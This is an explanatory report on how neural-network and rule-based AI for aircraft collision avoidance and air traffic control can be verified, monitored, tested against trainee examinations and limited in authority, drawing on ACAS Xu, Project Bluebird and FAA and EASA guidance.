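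*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier certification work on ACAS Xu, the version for drones, included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Simulating only encounters is far more efficient than counting flight hours, because ordinary flights rarely come close to a collision. Even if none of the 1.5 million encounters ended in a collision, that would show with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below one in 500,000, and only for encounters like those in the simulator.

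The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published joint standards for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 2018 and for ACAS Xu in 2020. Because the standards specify the logic, a manufacturer has to show that its equipment gives the specified advisories but does not have to justify each entry in the table.

ACAS X is a limited precedent. The FAA describes its risk models as products of machine learning, but the computer derived its table from penalties and probabilities that engineers can inspect. A sceptic can recompute any entry and see which penalty decided the result. Nobody can check a network trained on recorded traffic this way. Reinforcement learning falls between the two. Developers choose the rewards and the simulator, but training only approximates the best values, and nobody knows in advance where the approximation is poor.

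### From one table to 45 networks

The ACAS Xu table takes up more than two gigabytes, even after its developers reduced its size by a factor of about 180. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the 512 megabytes of memory in a recent flight management computer. To save space, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table.

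Katz and colleagues studied an early version with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with the time rounded to set values. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turns to the left or right. With 300 units per network, all 45 fit into less than three megabytes.

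Compression made the system harder to check exhaustively. Engineers can in principle check a table's finite entries one at a time. The networks also accept every value between those entries, so infinitely many inputs remain untested however many engineers try.

### How a solver proves a property

The units in these networks are *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which replace negative values with zero. Each unit is either active (it passes its value unchanged) or inactive (it outputs zero), and in both cases its output is a linear function of its input. Once each unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a set of linear equations and inequalities. A standard method called simplex can then determine whether any input satisfies them.

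To prove that a property always holds, a solver searches for an input that breaks it. Take a toy network whose input *x* lies between −1 and 1 and shows how far an intruder is to the left or right. The network has two units, *u* = max(0, *x*) and *v* = max(0, −*x*), and its output is *y* = *u* + *v*. An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1, so the solver looks for an *x* that makes *y* greater than 1:

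- If *u* is active and *v* inactive, *x* is at least 0 and *y* = *x*, which cannot exceed 1.
- If *u* is inactive and *v* active, *x* is at most 0 and *y* = −*x*, which cannot exceed 1 either.
- If both are active or both inactive, *x* must be 0, and so must *y*.

Every combination fails to produce a counterexample, so the property holds for all values of *x*, including those no tester would think to try. If the engineer had asked whether *y* always stays below 0.8, the search would have found a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.9.

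Two units have four combinations of cases, but 300 units have 2^300, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Katz and colleagues made the search manageable by delaying the splits. Their solver, Reluplex, starts with trial values that may break the ReLU rule in some units, then repairs those units one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to settle it. Each split also narrows the values that other units can take, and the researchers often found that splitting about 10% of the units was enough to determine the cases of all the others.

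### What the solvers found

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Some applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" gets a good score | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
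| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |
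| Three other properties about consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | Proved |

When Reluplex refuted the second property in 35 networks, the researchers found that the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this acceptable. The solver had produced the counterexamples, but the researchers had to explain the behaviour before they could decide whether it mattered, so engineers who rely on proofs still need some explanations, even if pilots do not.

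Rounding errors could also make the proofs wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. The researchers monitored and corrected these errors, but acknowledged that this does not strictly guarantee a correct result.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes how engineers used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But they also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This failure is enough reason to withhold approval, even if its cause is unknown. To repair the network, however, its developers would have to find out whether the rewards, the training encounters or something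 else caused the failure.

Whether a solver can handle a network depends as much on the range of inputs as on the network's size. The ACAS Xu networks are all the same size, but Reluplex settled one property of one network in eight minutes, needed 50 hours for another, and ran out of time on a third. Tools in the annual VNN-COMP contest have handled image networks with more than 100 million weights, but only for tiny changes to individual images. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex method to convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition. But Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of tools for collision avoidance in which none both gave complete answers and could handle large networks. For a proof over a wide range of flight conditions, a network of a few hundred units is still more realistic than one of a few million.

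### Properties that nobody wrote down

A proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to specify. Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns one advisory at one moment, so none of them rules out a series of turns that are individually reasonable but together take the aircraft left, then right, then back into the intruder's path.

Researchers have partly answered this objection with *reachability analysis*, which calculates every position the aircraft could reach as one advisory follows another. Christensen and colleagues report that it has been used to prove that simplified relatives of ACAS X avoid collisions over whole encounters. Those proofs depend on assumptions about how the aircraft move and how pilots respond, which someone also has to identify.

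Supporters can also reply that an explanation of one left turn covers only that turn, while a proof covers every input in the stated range. This is a good argument against relying on explanations of single decisions. It works less well against explanations given to developers, because a developer who learns that a network favours its previous advice can look for failures that nobody has listed. A better reply is that a requirement can be broad enough that nobody has to foresee particular failures, such as "the aircraft stay apart" or "the network always agrees with the table".

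### Monitors and their fallbacks

A runtime monitor can enforce the required separation between aircraft. In a demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a way for a test aircraft to avoid an intruder. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and the test aircraft's path under each plan, then checked whether the two would stay far enough apart. A selector chose which plan to fly. The engineers also ran the demonstration with a moving storm and with a deliberately defective network.

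A monitor greatly reduces what developers have to show about the network. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one such plan in 10,000. A dangerous plan then gets through once in ten million hours. Developers could support the figure for the network with about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, but testing directly for one failure in ten million hours would be too expensive. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. If both get the intruder's position from the same faulty transponder, they may well fail together.

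The monitor also needs a safe backup to switch to. The FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safety is not the primary system. A reasonable answer is that the backup may be safe but wasteful. It might turn away early and widely from every intruder, while the network finds a shorter detour that is just as safe. Using the network then saves time and fuel, and the backup limits the harm when the network is wrong.

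This answer is convincing for one drone and one intruder, but less so for a busy sector, where any turn away from one aircraft may be a turn towards another. Unlike a car, which can often stop when its software fails, an aircraft has to keep flying, and if the monitor intervenes too late, every remaining manoeuvre may be dangerous. If the fallback is a controller, the monitor has to hand over the traffic while the controller still has time to understand it. The FAA also asks whether the monitor's own model of the situation is correct and how confident anyone can be in the backup. These are conventional engineering questions, which is an advantage, but they still need answers.

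### Safety nets

A *safety net* makes a network's advisories match the table. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems that give horizontal and vertical advisories. They trained networks on every entry in the original tables, then tested them on the same entries and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the program first checks these corrections for the current situation and uses the network only if it finds no match.

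The network can legitimately be tested on its own training data, because the table contains every case that the system will ever look up. Such a test is normally a mistake because it does not show how a model handles new cases. Even a bad network would pass, with a longer list of corrections. Making that list requires finding the network's mistakes, but not explaining them.

The horizontal networks reproduced 99.65% of about 2.15 million entries, and the whole horizontal system occupies less than five megabytes. The vertical networks reproduced 97.77% of about 36.5 million entries. The remaining entries needed roughly 800,000 corrections, which account for nearly all of the vertical system's 223 megabytes. Both systems would fit into the 512 megabytes of a recent flight management computer. On a desktop processor, a decision took less than 50 millionths of a second on average, while collision-avoidance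 equipment has about a second to make one.

The guarantee applies only at the points in the table. Before consulting the safety net, the program rounds the actual situation to the nearest point. The horizontal table has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, or one every nine degrees if they are evenly spaced. At that spacing, rounding could shift an intruder 30,000 feet away sideways by about 2,400 feet. Instead of rounding, the original systems blend the values of neighbouring entries. A safety net from 2021 covered the space between points, because its developers used solvers to check 304,000 continuous regions. But they considered only one speed for each aircraft, and only encounters in which no time remained before the loss of vertical separation.

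The tables are also much smaller than the real ones. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and each of its networks covers 53,792 situations. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each comparable part of the full ACAS Xu would need to cover about 1.2 billion situations, so their memory figures do not show that a real system would fit.

A more basic limit is that a safety net needs a table of right answers. It reproduces any mistake in that table, and it cannot be used for a task such as finding a runway in a camera image, because no complete table exists for that task.

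### Testing every part of the domain

Without such a table, developers can at least show that their tests reach every part of the operational design domain. Stefani and colleagues, who found that old simulation data covered only 2.6% of the VerticalCAS domain, also describe how to close such gaps. Engineers first merge variables that describe much the same condition, such as the type and intensity of rain. They then work out how the remaining variables depend on one another, remove combinations that are physically impossible or pose no danger, and divide the rest into intervals, which are finer where small differences matter more for safety. Coverage is the share of the remaining combinations that contain at least one test, and must reach 100%. A program lists the combinations without a test, and engineers turn these into new simulated encounters until none are left.

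The physical argument for leaving out a combination can be quite simple. In VerticalCAS, a near collision requires the height difference to shrink to 100 feet by the closest approach. If the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute and the intruder flies level, the largest height difference that matters *τ* seconds beforehand is:

*h* = 100 + (3,200 / 60) × *τ* feet, up to the domain's limit of 1,500 feet.

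At ten seconds this is about 630 feet, so engineers do not need to test an intruder 1,000 feet above. But if the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the figure rises to about 1,170 feet, and engineers do need to test that encounter.

Testing inputs at equal intervals may not sample the model's behaviour evenly either. Stefani and colleagues point out that a network may represent two neighbouring inputs very differently internally, and two dissimilar inputs almost identically. A network could therefore change its advice several times within an interval that was tested only once.

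### What the draft industry standard asks for

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a draft standard for learned models in aircraft and air traffic systems, covers much of this evidence. Developers start with a conventional safety assessment, then treat the model and the software that prepares its data as one component with a clear boundary. Cofer's outline of an earlier draft describes the later steps. Developers define the operational design domain and show that their data represent it. They check how the trained model handles inputs between its training examples, small disturbances, and conditions near the edge of the domain. Finally, they implement the model by conventional methods and verify that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's hardware.

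*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists similar evidence for the FAA, including formal proofs, but leaves open how much would be enough for a given level of risk. The industry committee deals with that uncertainty by restricting what its standard covers. The standard's first issue applies only to models that developers train on labelled examples and that stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out human factors, which include most of what an operator might need explained. EUROCAE plans a separate document on human factors for the end of 2026 and a study of reinforcement learning for June 2027. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026.

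The draft also excludes any model whose failure would be worse than "major", the severity that corresponds to Level C on board aircraft. This rules out collision avoidance, the task for which researchers have the strongest proofs, because a wrong advisory could cause the collision it should prevent. Cofer suggested a different division in 2023. For models at Level D, tests of inputs and outputs might be nearly enough. Small networks with a few numerical inputs might qualify even at Level A, because engineers could use proofs or very dense testing to rule out unintended behaviour. Large image-based networks in critical roles would have to wait. The network in a camera-based landing aid is too large for a full proof, and engineers have no complete statement of what they would need to prove.

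## The case for AI that reasons in controllers' own terms

Proofs and monitors are meant for networks whose reasoning nobody can read. Some researchers prefer to keep such networks out of the decision and build the procedure from steps that a controller already knows, such as "these two will meet head-on, so move each one to its left". The program's reasons are then the steps it took. No second program writes them, so a false explanation like the one for Pittsburgh could not arise in the same way. By contrast, a decision tree fitted to a neural network afterwards only approximates the network and may disagree with it.

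A readable rule can still be a bad rule, but a controller can spot the mistake before anyone uses it.

Project Bluebird is a large attempt to build such programs for air traffic control. Its partners are NATS, the company that controls much of Britain's airspace, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, which researches data science and AI. They have developed several *agents*, programs that issue *clearances* (instructions to climb, descend or turn) to simulated aircraft. Today's tools predict conflicts but do not suggest clearances. Karp and Iannotta, in the magazine *Aerospace America*, describe plans for a 2026 trial in which an agent would receive live traffic data but instruct only simulated copies of the aircraft. The partners expect agents to advise controllers long before any agent works alone.

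### Three ways to choose a clearance

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the agents. The first, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers, discussions with instructors and training material. The rules form a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an instruction. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and gets aircraft to their cruising level sooner. Hawk chooses only the next clearance. If a controller asks why Hawk turned an aircraft, the answer is the branch it followed and the other aircraft that posed the risk.

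Falcon has no such rules. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of points with an altitude at each, generates many variations and scores them for safety, efficiency and whether the aircraft leaves the sector as agreed. It then concentrates the next round of variations around the best ones. To choose which aircraft to plan together, Falcon first looks for the most efficient path for an aircraft entering the sector. It then finds the aircraft that constrain this path, and the aircraft that constrain those, and optimises all their plans jointly (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*). If aircraft A conflicts with B, and B's easiest way out leads towards C, Hawk would deal with A and B now and with C later, while Falcon would plan for all three together.

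Anyone can read Falcon's plan, but Falcon chose it only because it scored better than the others Falcon tried. Controllers who watched both agents found Falcon's fuller plans harder to interpret.

The third agent, Mallard, combines familiar manoeuvres with a plan for the whole sector. Kent, De Ath and colleagues designed it because a standard manoeuvre can solve one conflict but cause a worse one later, which an agent like Hawk may not predict (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026). Before issuing any clearance, Mallard picks manoeuvres from a ranked library and tests each in BluebirdDT, the project's *digital twin* (a simulation of the airspace built from real data).

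Mallard works only in *systemised airspace*, where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes. In Mallard's version, each route has a spare lane 3.5 nautical miles to either side. Limiting aircraft to these lanes removes most of the choices. A controller who directs an aircraft in steps of five degrees has 72 headings to choose from. With 20 cruising levels, that makes 1,440 combinations for one aircraft and about two million for a pair. With three lanes instead of 72 headings, those numbers fall to 60 and 3,600.

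### One conflict, from detection to plan

Every few seconds, Mallard takes in the position, speed and flight plan of each aircraft in the sector and of those due within 15 minutes. It gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, ignoring the others, and simulates the next hour. The simulations include different winds, slow responses from pilots and a loss of radio contact that leaves aircraft flying without further instructions for 15 minutes.

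Suppose the simulation shows that two aircraft will meet head-on in 13 minutes, at 33,000 feet on the same route. Mallard classifies the conflict by the aircraft's vertical movement (both level), relative heading (head-on) and relative speed (similar). It distinguishes four vertical cases, three of heading and three of speed, so there are 36 classes, each with its own ranked list of strategies. Mallard also identifies the parts of the two plans that cause the conflict, which here are the instructions to follow the centre of the route at the same level. The aircraft's later descents don't contribute to the conflict, so Mallard doesn't change them.

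The first strategy for a head-on conflict is for each aircraft to move to the lane on its left. Because the aircraft are flying in opposite directions, these lanes are on opposite sides of the route, seven nautical miles apart. If each aircraft strays by up to one mile, at least five miles remain, which is the required separation. Kent and colleagues treat this separation as guaranteed, but the navigation standard, RNAV 1, requires one-mile accuracy for only 95% of flight time.

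Mallard adds the lane change to both plans and simulates the whole sector again. If one of the aircraft now comes too close to a third on a neighbouring route, Mallard works through the strategies for this new conflict. It may not send the first aircraft back to the right, because until the original pair have passed each other, a later change may only reinforce an earlier one. This rule stops the program from switching endlessly between two incompatible solutions. If no strategy removes the new conflict, Mallard undoes the lane change and tries the next strategy on the original list, which is for one aircraft to descend.

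Mallard accepts the first plan that leaves no conflict anywhere in the sector, even if a more efficient plan exists. It tries at most three changes in a row before backtracking. With six strategies for every conflict, the search would need no more than 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 rounds of simulation. If every combination fails, Mallard sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a controller, which the developers count as a failure.

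Mallard ties each clearance to a condition instead of a time. The descending aircraft returns to its level when the two have passed each other, not at 14:23, so the plan still makes sense if a headwind delays one of them. For this conflict, the record would contain roughly the following:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Conflict | Two aircraft, head-on, both level, similar speeds, 13 minutes ahead |
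| Cause | Both plans follow the centre of the route at 33,000 feet |
| First strategy | Lane change; undone because it led to an unsolved conflict with a third aircraft |
| Second strategy | One aircraft descends; no conflict left in the sector |
| Clearance | Descend to 32,000 feet now |
| End of the manoeuvre | The two aircraft have passed each other |

An investigator could replay these steps in order, and an instructor could object to any of them. During live traffic, Kent and colleagues propose showing the controller only the planned paths, the clearances ready to issue and any conflict alerts, unless the controller asks for the reasons.

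The reason recorded for the failed lane change is harder to check than the rest of the record. The simulator predicted a conflict with a third aircraft, and that prediction depends on statistical models of how aircraft fly. According to Karp and Iannotta, the researchers had ten million historical flight records for developing the agents and calibrating the twin. Mallard's choice of manoeuvre is therefore readable, but it relies on a forecast that is less so. This is still an improvement, because engineers can compare a forecast with what the aircraft did, while a choice between two safe manoeuvres often has no right answer.

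The simulations also cover only a sample of what might happen. Even with a perfect simulator, a plan that stays safe in 100 randomly chosen combinations of wind and pilot response could still have a failure risk as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

The evidence for Mallard itself is preliminary. Working controllers and instructors who went through examples found that its logic broadly matched their own reasoning. The developers have built its main parts and run them on a few simple scenarios.

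### An examination for trainees

Hawk and Falcon have also taken a version of the test that NATS sets for trainee controllers. Trainees take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting the course for machines, with 15 workshops for controllers and instructors, and recreated the exercises in BluebirdDT. Developers can run the training exercises as often as they like, but the three 30-minute examination exercises stay hidden from the agents, as they do from trainees.

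An instructor watches each run and grades every competency on a four-point scale, with written reasons. A certified assessor then considers the three reports together and judges each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a pattern of errors may, and a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency. The machine version covers safety, controlling, planning and coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector as agreed). It leaves out communication and human factors, on which trainees are also graded.

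The researchers checked whether instructors could grade agents consistently. They mixed replays of trainees and agents, and at least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs. Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all graders rank the runs identically, was 0.64, which is well above chance but still allows for real disagreement. The instructors were as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees. The researchers also replayed trainees' instructions in BluebirdDT to see whether the aircraft flew as they had in the college's simulator. Average horizontal errors were about a quarter of a nautical mile or less.

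| Agent and date of test | Good enough in | Not good enough in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Nothing | All four competencies |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed. Falcon failed on safety even though no aircraft lost separation in any of its exercises. The assessor noted that separation also held throughout Hawk's exercises, but listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

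These failures come from the way the course defines safety. Controllers learn to issue clearances that would keep aircraft apart even if the controller never spoke to them again. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another, and a prediction shows it passing six miles behind. Clearing it all the way up will work if the prediction is right. The course teaches controllers to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, or turn one of them first, so that a slow climb or a lost radio cannot bring them together. Mallard applies much the same standard when it simulates a loss of radio contact, but it has not yet taken the examination.

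Hawk's improvement supports the case for readable rules. In January, the assessor found that three aircraft had missed their exit levels and that Hawk seemed to plan only a short way ahead. The developers changed the rules so that Hawk gave more priority to exit levels, detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. In August, every aircraft left at its agreed level. To correct a learned agent, developers would have had to change its rewards or training exercises, retrain it and see what else had changed, because they could not have edited the rule at fault. But the study describes only three examination exercises, so Hawk was probably retested on the same ones after its developers had read detailed reports of its mistakes.

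### What a pass would show

Suppose the three exercises contain 60 conflicts and a candidate resolves all of them safely. This result alone shows, with 95% confidence, only that the candidate fails in fewer than about one conflict in 20. Examiners accept so little evidence from trainees because they know that a person who understands why two crossing aircraft need attention is unlikely to forget it when the next pair crosses at a slightly different angle. Trainees also have further courses and supervised work to complete before they control traffic alone.

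A neural network may give different advice in two cases that look alike to a controller, and a rule-based agent may have no suitable rule for the next case. Passing a test therefore supports a weaker conclusion about a machine than about a person.

Readability makes up for some of the difference. With Hawk, a reviewer can look up the branch that handled a conflict in the examination and see which other conflicts would follow the same branch, so one test can stand for many, as in the landing-gear program. Falcon and neural networks have no branches to look up. Any machine can still take thousands of exercises, which no trainee can, but grading them is difficult. Carvell and colleagues brought in instructors because, they argue, good controlling is hard to express in numbers, though they hope to turn the instructors' comments into numerical measures.

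The machine version of the examination also leaves out some competencies, so a pass would not show that an agent has them. One is checking that pilots repeat instructions correctly. In BluebirdDT, the agents send text commands in a fixed format, so the simulated pilots never mishear them. An agent could therefore pass every part of the examination without showing that it can catch a misheard altitude.

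The grades also depend partly on resemblance to human controllers. Falcon did less well than Hawk in controlling because it tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques that the course teaches. An odd technique may suggest poor understanding in a trainee, but not necessarily in an optimiser. Unfamiliar patterns are still harder to follow, which matters if a person has to monitor the traffic and take over.

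The examination is therefore more useful for rejecting agents than for approving them. Six failures to ensure separation in an hour and a half of traffic are a good reason to keep an agent away from real aircraft, whether or not it reasons like a trainee.

### Does readability cost performance?

The main objection to readable agents is that they may control traffic less well than learned ones. Kent and colleagues accept some loss of performance by design, since Mallard can only use manoeuvres from its library and stops at the first safe plan. Measuring this loss requires running readable and learned methods on the same traffic, which researchers have done mainly with drones.

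The usual readable method in these comparisons is a geometric rule. *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026) describes a common one, Modified Voltage Potential. When two aircraft are about to come too close, the rule calculates the smallest velocity change that keeps them apart. If an aircraft has several conflicts at once, the rule adds the changes together, which can go wrong in dense traffic. If avoiding one intruder requires a left turn and avoiding another requires an equal right turn, the corrections cancel out and the aircraft flies straight between them.

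*Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2024) compared a rule of this family with reinforcement learning. The simulated drones climbed or descended through layers of cruising drones, at densities from 25 to 300 aircraft per square nautical mile. As the density increased, the learned method began to outperform the rule. In *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learned method acted early, against neighbouring aircraft that were not yet in conflict, which suggests one possible reason for this result.

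Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, also found an advantage for learned policies. They simulated two fleets of delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas, where the drones could only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Two fleets with learned policies resolved conflicts better than two fleets with strong rule-based policies. The researchers also report safer interaction when one fleet used a learned policy and the other used rules.

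The evidence is mixed. *Improving Algorithm Conflict Resolution Manoeuvres with Reinforcement Learning*, from Delft University of Technology, concludes that reinforcement learning could not yet match geometric methods in practice. It proposes using learning to improve the rules that a geometric method applies. The manoeuvre would still follow from geometry that an engineer can check, but the choices made by the learned part would still need explaining.

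These studies are weaker evidence about Mallard than they seem. The rule that Groot and colleagues tested takes effect only when there is a conflict and evaluates just one action ahead, while their learned method controls the drone at every step. The learned method's advantage may come from planning ahead, which Mallard also does, with readable steps. Keeping drones 50 metres apart is also a different problem from keeping airliners five nautical miles apart using spoken instructions.

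Bluebird's work on reinforcement learning is at an earlier stage than Hawk or Falcon. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simplified tasks with one or two aircraft. A first version averaged 113 instructions per half-hour run because its rewards did not discourage constant small corrections. A penalty for frequent instructions reduced this to 14.5, and merging repeated small turns into one larger turn reduced it to 7.2. When the agent also had to keep two aircraft apart, the figure rose to 81, and the aircraft lost separation in one run out of 100. With a version that chose from a wider range of turns, they lost separation in nine.

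Neither Hawk nor Falcon lost separation in its examinations, but each had only three runs, in different traffic, so the methods cannot be ranked from these results. Researchers could use the trainee exercises to rank methods, because any agent that can send commands to BluebirdDT can take them. The published results cover only Hawk and Falcon, and the claim that making an agent's reasoning readable reduces its performance in en route control remains untested.

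### When the library grows

A readable method may also become unreadable as its developers improve it. Mallard has 36 classes of conflict. With six strategies in each, its lists would contain 216 entries, which an instructor could review in a day or two. Kent and colleagues expect to extend the library, and suggest that controllers' preferences may depend on weather, temporary restrictions, traffic flow and the needs of neighbouring sectors. If five such circumstances could each be present or absent, each list could have 32 versions, for a total of 6,912 entries.

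The record of a single conflict would hardly get longer, so controllers and investigators would lose little. Certifiers would lose more, because they need to know what the agent will do in all the conflicts it may meet. They could not learn this by reading the library's entries, since each choice also depends on the simulation. A slightly stronger wind could turn a lane change from just acceptable to just unacceptable, and Mallard would then order a descent instead. Both records would be clear, but nobody could have predicted from the library alone at what wind strength Mallard would switch. To find such boundaries, engineers would need the dense testing or proofs that they use for neural networks.

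Mallard has stayed simple so far largely because its airspace is simple. On the afternoon of thunderstorms over Ohio, aircraft would have to leave their fixed routes to fly around the weather. Kent and colleagues would not use Mallard in those conditions and would return control to people or other tools. An agent that could direct aircraft around the storms would again have to choose among headings, which would raise the number of combinations for each pair of aircraft from 3,600 to two million.

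## The case for limiting what AI may decide

Mallard's developers would hand control back to people in a storm. Some people in aviation similarly think that an AI system should not have the authority to decide if nobody can check or explain how it reasons. Such a system could still give advice, as long as a person is free to ignore it.

### What pilots and controllers ask for

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a 2025 joint position paper from the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), argues that AI should offer pilots options and never a fixed outcome. The pilot should see how the system selected the options and the confidence level it assigned them, then choose one or none and start any action that follows. If other automation acts on the AI system's output, the pilot must be able to override it. An AI aid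 could therefore list Pittsburgh and Buffalo as places to divert, but could not start the diversion. In EASA's terms, this would keep AI in the cockpit at roughly Level 1.

The associations' main reason for limiting AI is accountability. If a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable for the result, and people may act to shift liability rather than to get the best outcome. For example, a captain who thinks Buffalo is the better choice might accept the system's choice of Pittsburgh to avoid blame. The associations argue that as long as operators are responsible for the outcome, they need control, understanding and authority to match.

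They also object to how some regulators talk about trust. They argue that trust should result from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training, and that promoting it as "a branding exercise" would make AI systems less safe. The objection is sound, because a campaign that makes pilots more confident in a system, without changing the system or what they know about it, improves safety only if they trusted it too little before. The associations want pilots to challenge an AI system's output where necessary, which such a campaign would discourage.

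Besides limits on AI's authority, they want regulators to certify AI to the same standard as any other system. They consider "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks even as advisers, including small ones whose behaviour engineers have proved. That seems too strict for some uses. If a neural network warns that a pump is wearing out, a mechanic can open the panel and check. As long as the usual inspections continue, a missed warning leaves the aircraft no worse off than before.

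The rule about options also works poorly in emergencies. TCAS gives each crew one instruction because two crews choosing for themselves might both climb or both descend. The associations write that AI should have no more authority than a normal aircraft system. That could allow a certified system to give a single instruction, but they do not explain how this limit fits with "never a fixed outcome".

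American controllers want humans, not AI, to keep aircraft separated. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* that Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said in April 2026 that "humans will separate airplanes". Daniels welcomed AI for planning, saying that controllers have lacked a system that helps manage the airspace before the day begins. He told WYSU (2026) that when technology handles more of the routine work, controllers can handle more of the critical work.

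Daniels's limit is easier to apply than the pilots', because anyone can tell whether a program issues instructions to aircraft, while engineers may disagree about whether they understand a network. But Daniels's limit is also looser, because it does not require anyone to understand the planning tool.

### A cap based on the harm a failure could do

EASA also limits AI according to how severe a failure could be. Under its 2024 concept paper, EASA would at first exclude components trained by supervised learning from the highest assurance levels, which are A and B for software on board aircraft. It would accept unsupervised learning only at the lowest safety-related level. In unsupervised learning, a program looks for patterns in data without being given the right answers, for example by grouping flights that follow similar paths.

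Testing time suggests one reason to draw the line between B and C. The table shows how long a company would have to test a function on 100 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that the function fails no more often than the tolerated rate.

| Level | Hours without a failure | Time for 100 aircraft | Learned components under EASA's initial cap |
|---|---|---|---|
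| A | 3 billion | 8,200 years | None |
| B | 30 million | 82 years | None |
| C | 300,000 | 10 months | Supervised learning |
| D | 3,000 | 3 days | Supervised and unsupervised learning |

At Level C, but not at Level B, a determined company could make up for some of the missing analysis by testing. The draft industry standard for learned models also stops at Level C severity.

A cap on harm covers some systems that a limit on authority would not. A camera-based landing aid that only shows the crew their position has little authority, but displaying the wrong position close to the ground could destroy the aircraft. A program that tuned the radio by itself would have more authority, but its errors would usually do less damage. Regulators therefore have reason to use both limits.

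The cap is provisional, since EASA describes the 2024 objectives as a first usable set and expects them to change as research develops. Extending the guidance to a new technique does not by itself raise the cap, as the treatment of unsupervised learning shows.

### SMART, where people keep the final say

The FAA's SMART system (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) is a practical example of a limit on authority. In June 2026, the FAA chose the software company Air Space Intelligence to build it. The 12-year contract is worth $875 million, according to *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* (Shepardson, 2026). *MODERN SKIES* (FAA, 2026) describes SMART as part of a larger system that the national command centre will use to balance traffic against capacity.

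The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* calls the system a "planning layer" and states that controllers remain responsible for separation. SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty, to predict where demand will exceed capacity and recommend changes to schedules and routes. The FAA hopes eventually to find such problems days, weeks or months ahead.

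Pope (2026) reports in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* that specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which forwards them to the facilities that manage the affected airspace. Local managers there decide whether to act. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers, not the software, remain in charge.

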